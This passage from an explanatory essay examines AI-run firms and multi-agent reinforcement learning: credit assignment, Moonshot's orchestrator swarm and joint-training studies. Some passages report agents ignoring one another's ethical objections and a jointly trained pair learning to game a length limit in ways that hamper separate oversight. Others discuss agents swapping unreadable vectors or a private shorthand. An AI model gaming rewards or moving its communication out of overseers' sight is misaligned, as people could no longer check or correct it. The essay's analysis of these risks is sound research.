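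### Why human firms divide their work

People specialise partly because learning a trade takes years. A developer trains a model once, and every copy then has the skill, so Patel expects firms to give their AIs far more expertise than any employee could acquire. Copies may still specialise, because complex skills seem to take up many weights, though facts take up far fewer. Patel points out that Llama-7B, a small model, already stores more knowledge about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has. A firm that rents models from several suppliers can't copy a skill from one to another, so it still has reason to give each model the work that model does best.

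Limited attention is another reason. No chief executive can read every report. In Patel's firm, many copies of a model can read reports and review code, and their number depends only on how many chips the firm pays for. But each copy sees only its own context, and models still reason less well over very long texts. The firm therefore has to decide which copy reads what, whoever supplies the models.

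Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners can't run an economy well, because much of the knowledge they need is about particular times and places, and only the people there have it. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, but a copy that has worked with one customer for a month has knowledge that the others lack. Patel expects the central model to absorb such knowledge through written summaries, internal vectors or direct changes to its weights. Summaries can leave out what matters, and changing the weights requires models that can learn on the job. If the models come from different suppliers, their owners may also have commercial reasons not to share what the models learn.

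In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate work. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier and negotiating a contract. Managing people has costs too, so a firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying it outside. Patel argues that AI will reduce internal costs so much that firms will probably become much larger.

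This conclusion holds only if AI reduces internal costs by more than market costs. AI agents could also lower market costs by comparing thousands of suppliers, negotiating with them and checking their work. Suppose a task costs a firm $10 to manage internally and $12 to arrange through the market. If AI reduces these costs to $2 and $1, the firm should start buying what it used to do itself. A company that rents its models already relies on the market for part of its work, and accepts the risk that a supplier may raise prices or retire a model.

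Finally, employees have their own interests, and firms spend a lot on supervision and incentives to keep them working towards the firm's goals. Patel expects this problem to disappear among copies of one model but to get worse between the AI managers, who know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who know almost nothing. The prediction about copies seems too optimistic. In the consultancy experiment, agents with the same weights ignored one another's ethical objections, so identical weights did not make them act as one. Models from different suppliers are less likely to share a bad aim, but a buyer can't inspect how each supplier trained its model.

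### One reward for the whole firm

In the 2024 conversation, Patel asked whether training could determine what each agent in an AI firm should change, as managers do for each department when a human firm has a bad quarter. Agents would sell, design and edit, and all would learn from one signal, such as whether the firm made a profit or whether an architect's client liked the blueprints. This is *end-to-end training*. Nobody would have to specify what a good sales call or draft looks like, and the agents could adapt to one another.

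Douglas replied that this would work "in the limit" and called it the dream of reinforcement learning, but he did not expect it to be the first approach to work. He said people would have to take great care to give the systems the right signals. Bricken added that a model can't learn from a reward it never receives.

If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, and there is a 37% chance that 10,000 attempts will produce no success. Success can easily be this rare in a long job. If a job has ten stages and the agents get each one right 40% of the time, they complete the whole job about once in 9,500 attempts. Training each stage separately until it succeeds 80% of the time raises this to about one attempt in nine, which is a good reason to train the stages separately before training the whole system together.

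Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and learn from the differences in reward. If a model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts, then eight attempts will all fail more than 99.9% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them.

Attempts to run a firm would also be slow and expensive. Profit takes months to measure, so developers would need a simulated market with realistic customers. Current experiments are much smaller. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed research up to May 2026 and found that most academic work used runs of 10 to 100 steps. The longest run a company had reported for a system with a trained orchestrator was 4,000 steps.

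Markets already apply a slower form of training on profit, because unprofitable firms close. Patel's essay cites Gwern Branwen's observation that human firms can't copy themselves, so a successful one can't reliably pass on what makes it good. Owners could copy a whole AI firm, try variations and keep the most profitable versions. They would not need to know which part caused the success, but each trial would give them only one result to learn from. With either method, the firm would also learn any profitable misconduct that nobody caught.

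### Which agent earned the reward

*Credit assignment* means working out which part of a system caused its result. A common training method gives each attempt a score called its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a team attempts a question four times and succeeds once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the successful attempt an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

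If every agent receives the team's advantage, training teaches an agent to repeat a false report it made in a successful attempt, and discourages an agent from finding the right document if it did so in a failed one. Zhang describes other difficulties. An agent that contributes almost nothing can share the credit for a success. A message warning that a plan will fail can save a run of 1,500 steps, but it gets the same credit as routine messages. When an orchestrator creates an extra subagent, nobody sees how the job would have gone without it.

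### Moonshot's swarm trains only the orchestrator

Moonshot avoided most of this problem in its agent swarm, which it introduced with the general model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The orchestrator is trained to decide when to create subagents and what tasks to give them, while the subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model. According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company chose not to train them together because it would be unclear which agent was responsible for a result, and training would be unstable. The orchestrator therefore handles a subagent's answer like the result of any other tool.

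During training, the orchestrator's reward is

*r* = *λ*₁ × *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance).

The first term rewards creating subagents, because an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself, a problem Moonshot calls serial collapse. An orchestrator could exploit that term by creating subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last term measures the quality of the final result. Moonshot gradually reduces *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the last term.

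Moonshot also limits the number of *critical steps*, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the total is 63 steps but only 41 are critical. Dividing the same work evenly would reduce the critical steps to 22. The limit therefore rewards an even division of work, and extra subagents help only if they reduce the number of steps the slowest subagent takes.

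| Test | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| Collecting many items (WideSearch) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large jobs | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. The gain on BrowseComp is less impressive than it looks, because a single agent that discarded old material when its context filled up scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm. The comparisons also don't separate the effect of using several agents from the effect of training the orchestrator. Still, the swarm is the most important industrial example so far. Zhang found no other company that had publicly described training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, although OpenAI and Anthropic both sell products that run subagents.

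### Training orchestrator and subagents together

Later in 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained a main agent and its subagents at the same time for web research. Both roles share one set of weights, from Ling-3-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters that uses about 5 billion on each token. A separate judge model, which has the correct answer to the question, labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A subagent can't receive a negative advantage for a helpful report or a positive one for a harmful report. The team's advantage applies unchanged to neutral reports and to the main agent.

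The table compares this method with simpler ones on BrowseComp. All three forms of reinforcement learning started from the model in the first row, which had learned only from examples. The last column gives critical steps per question.

| Training | Correct | Harmful reports | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.5% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Reinforcement learning, main agent only | 70.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
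| Reinforcement learning, all agents, shared credit | 71.0% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Reinforcement learning, all agents, judged credit | 73.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Credit assignment mattered here, since training all the agents with shared credit made the system slightly less accurate. Judged credit raised accuracy by only one point, which could be chance, but it cut critical steps by two fifths. These runs had no rewards for creating subagents or finishing subtasks, so the second row does not show that Moonshot's approach fails.

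Most of the improvement came before any joint reinforcement learning. The original model scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with subagents, so delegating didn't help it. Learning from examples raised the score with subagents to 72.5%. After all the training, the model scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents. Delegation therefore seems to be a skill that models can learn, and so far they have learned most of it by imitation.

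A teacher model can give more detailed feedback than a judge. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAgent-OPD*, trained a small Qwen3 model to play a leader, several searchers and an answerer. They first trained a simpler system with one searcher and one answerer, and used the result as a teacher. Then they trained the full team. The leader and the answerer learned mainly from correct answers, while each word piece that a searcher wrote received the score

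0.01 × ln(teacher's probability / searcher's probability).

If the teacher gives a search term a probability of 0.6 and the searcher gives it 0.3, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69, and training makes the searcher more likely to write that term. This eases both obstacles for the searchers, because they get feedback on every token even if the team never finds the answer. The method works only if the developer can first train a teacher that does the part's job well, which is much easier for searching than for running a company.

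The trained team averaged 38.7% across seven sets of questions, compared with 28.6% before training and 36.1% for the simpler system that served as the teacher. The team could take up to 12 steps and the simpler system only 5, so some of the team's advantage over it may come from extra computation. The best of five other trained search systems scored 37.4%. A version of the team that used a judge's scores to reward the searchers scored only 34.6%, so a judge does not always help.

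*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares jointly trained teams with teams that use copies of one model, trained by itself, in every role. The experiments used Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. The copies matched or outperformed the jointly trained teams in two of the three designs, one with voting and one with an orchestrator and workers.

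Joint training did better only in the third design, where an evaluator could send a generator's answer back for revision, and only if the two had separate LoRA adapters. On mathematics with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, that pair scored 57.6%, compared with 49.9% for the model trained alone and giving a single answer. The evaluator learned to return answers that hit the length limit, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. Letting the single model write longer answers closed most of the gap for the larger models, so the pair had largely learned to get round the length limit. Each version was trained only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

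The generator in this pair often left its first answer unfinished unless that answer was likely to be correct. Someone who tested the generator alone would underestimate it, because its behaviour made sense only with that evaluator. Joint training can therefore make it harder to oversee each module separately.

All of these experiments use questions or tasks with a checkable result, and none involves training on anything close to profit. They also provide little evidence about a network of specialists, because Moonshot's subagents are earlier versions of the orchestrator's model, and the systems of Wu and Sun use one set of weights for every role. Zeng and colleagues, however, found that separate adapters usually learned faster and reached higher scores than a shared one. Much of that difference disappeared when they corrected how training weighted the roles, because an evaluator's short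 answers had been counting too heavily.

Joint training might teach agents to pass on discoveries that matter to the others, which Cognition has not yet managed to get them to do. Yan says models fail at this because they never had to do it in training, and that managers give overly detailed instructions because they were trained on small jobs. Joint training would not necessarily teach the research teams above to share discoveries, since their subagents mainly answer the question they receive. Developers would need training tasks in which one agent's discovery changes what another should do, and a reward that depends on passing it on.

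### Communication without text

A system trained as one would not have to communicate in words. Inside a language model, each token is a *vector*, a list of often thousands of numbers, which each layer updates. To write, the model has to reduce its last vector to a choice of one token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that choice carries at most

log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits.

A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, as much as 4,200 tokens hold. Much of that room may hold nothing another agent could use, which would make the real advantage far smaller. Douglas also pointed out that later steps within one model read stored calculations from earlier steps as well as the written tokens. Agents that exchange only text lose those calculations.

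When Patel asked in 2024 how much better agents would work if they shared vectors, Douglas said it was hard to know. He gave the example of a picture, which is difficult to describe in words and might be easier to convey in a denser form. Patel was much more confident in his essay, predicting "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" between copies.

Copies of one model use the same internal code, but different models need a translator. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes how to train one. The non-language agent learned its task by playing against itself, and a small network called a projector turns its internal vectors into vectors that the language model can take as input. Training has two stages:

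1. The language model stays fixed while the projector learns to present the agent's vectors so that the model can predict which actions the agent favours.
2. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the projector and the language model together, while the agent stays fixed.

The projector learns what to present, and the language model learns how to reason about it. A company can train models this way only if it has access to the internals of both. With closed models from different suppliers, it normally has to pass text between them.

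People can't read vectors directly, so staff would no longer be able to follow the messages between agents. Bricken suggested a compromise in which agents exchange *features*, which are patterns that researchers extract from a model's vectors by a method called dictionary learning. People can understand many of these features. Any information the method failed to extract would be lost or remain unreadable.

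Patel's essay also gives a reason why firms might keep tokens. An agent that has to put its findings into a short message must first work out what matters. But the tokens would not have to form ordinary language. If training rewards only the final result, agents have no incentive to keep their messages clear to people and could gradually develop a private shorthand. Wu and colleagues penalise moving too far from the original model's behaviour, which should slow such a change, but they did not test whether people could still understand the messages.
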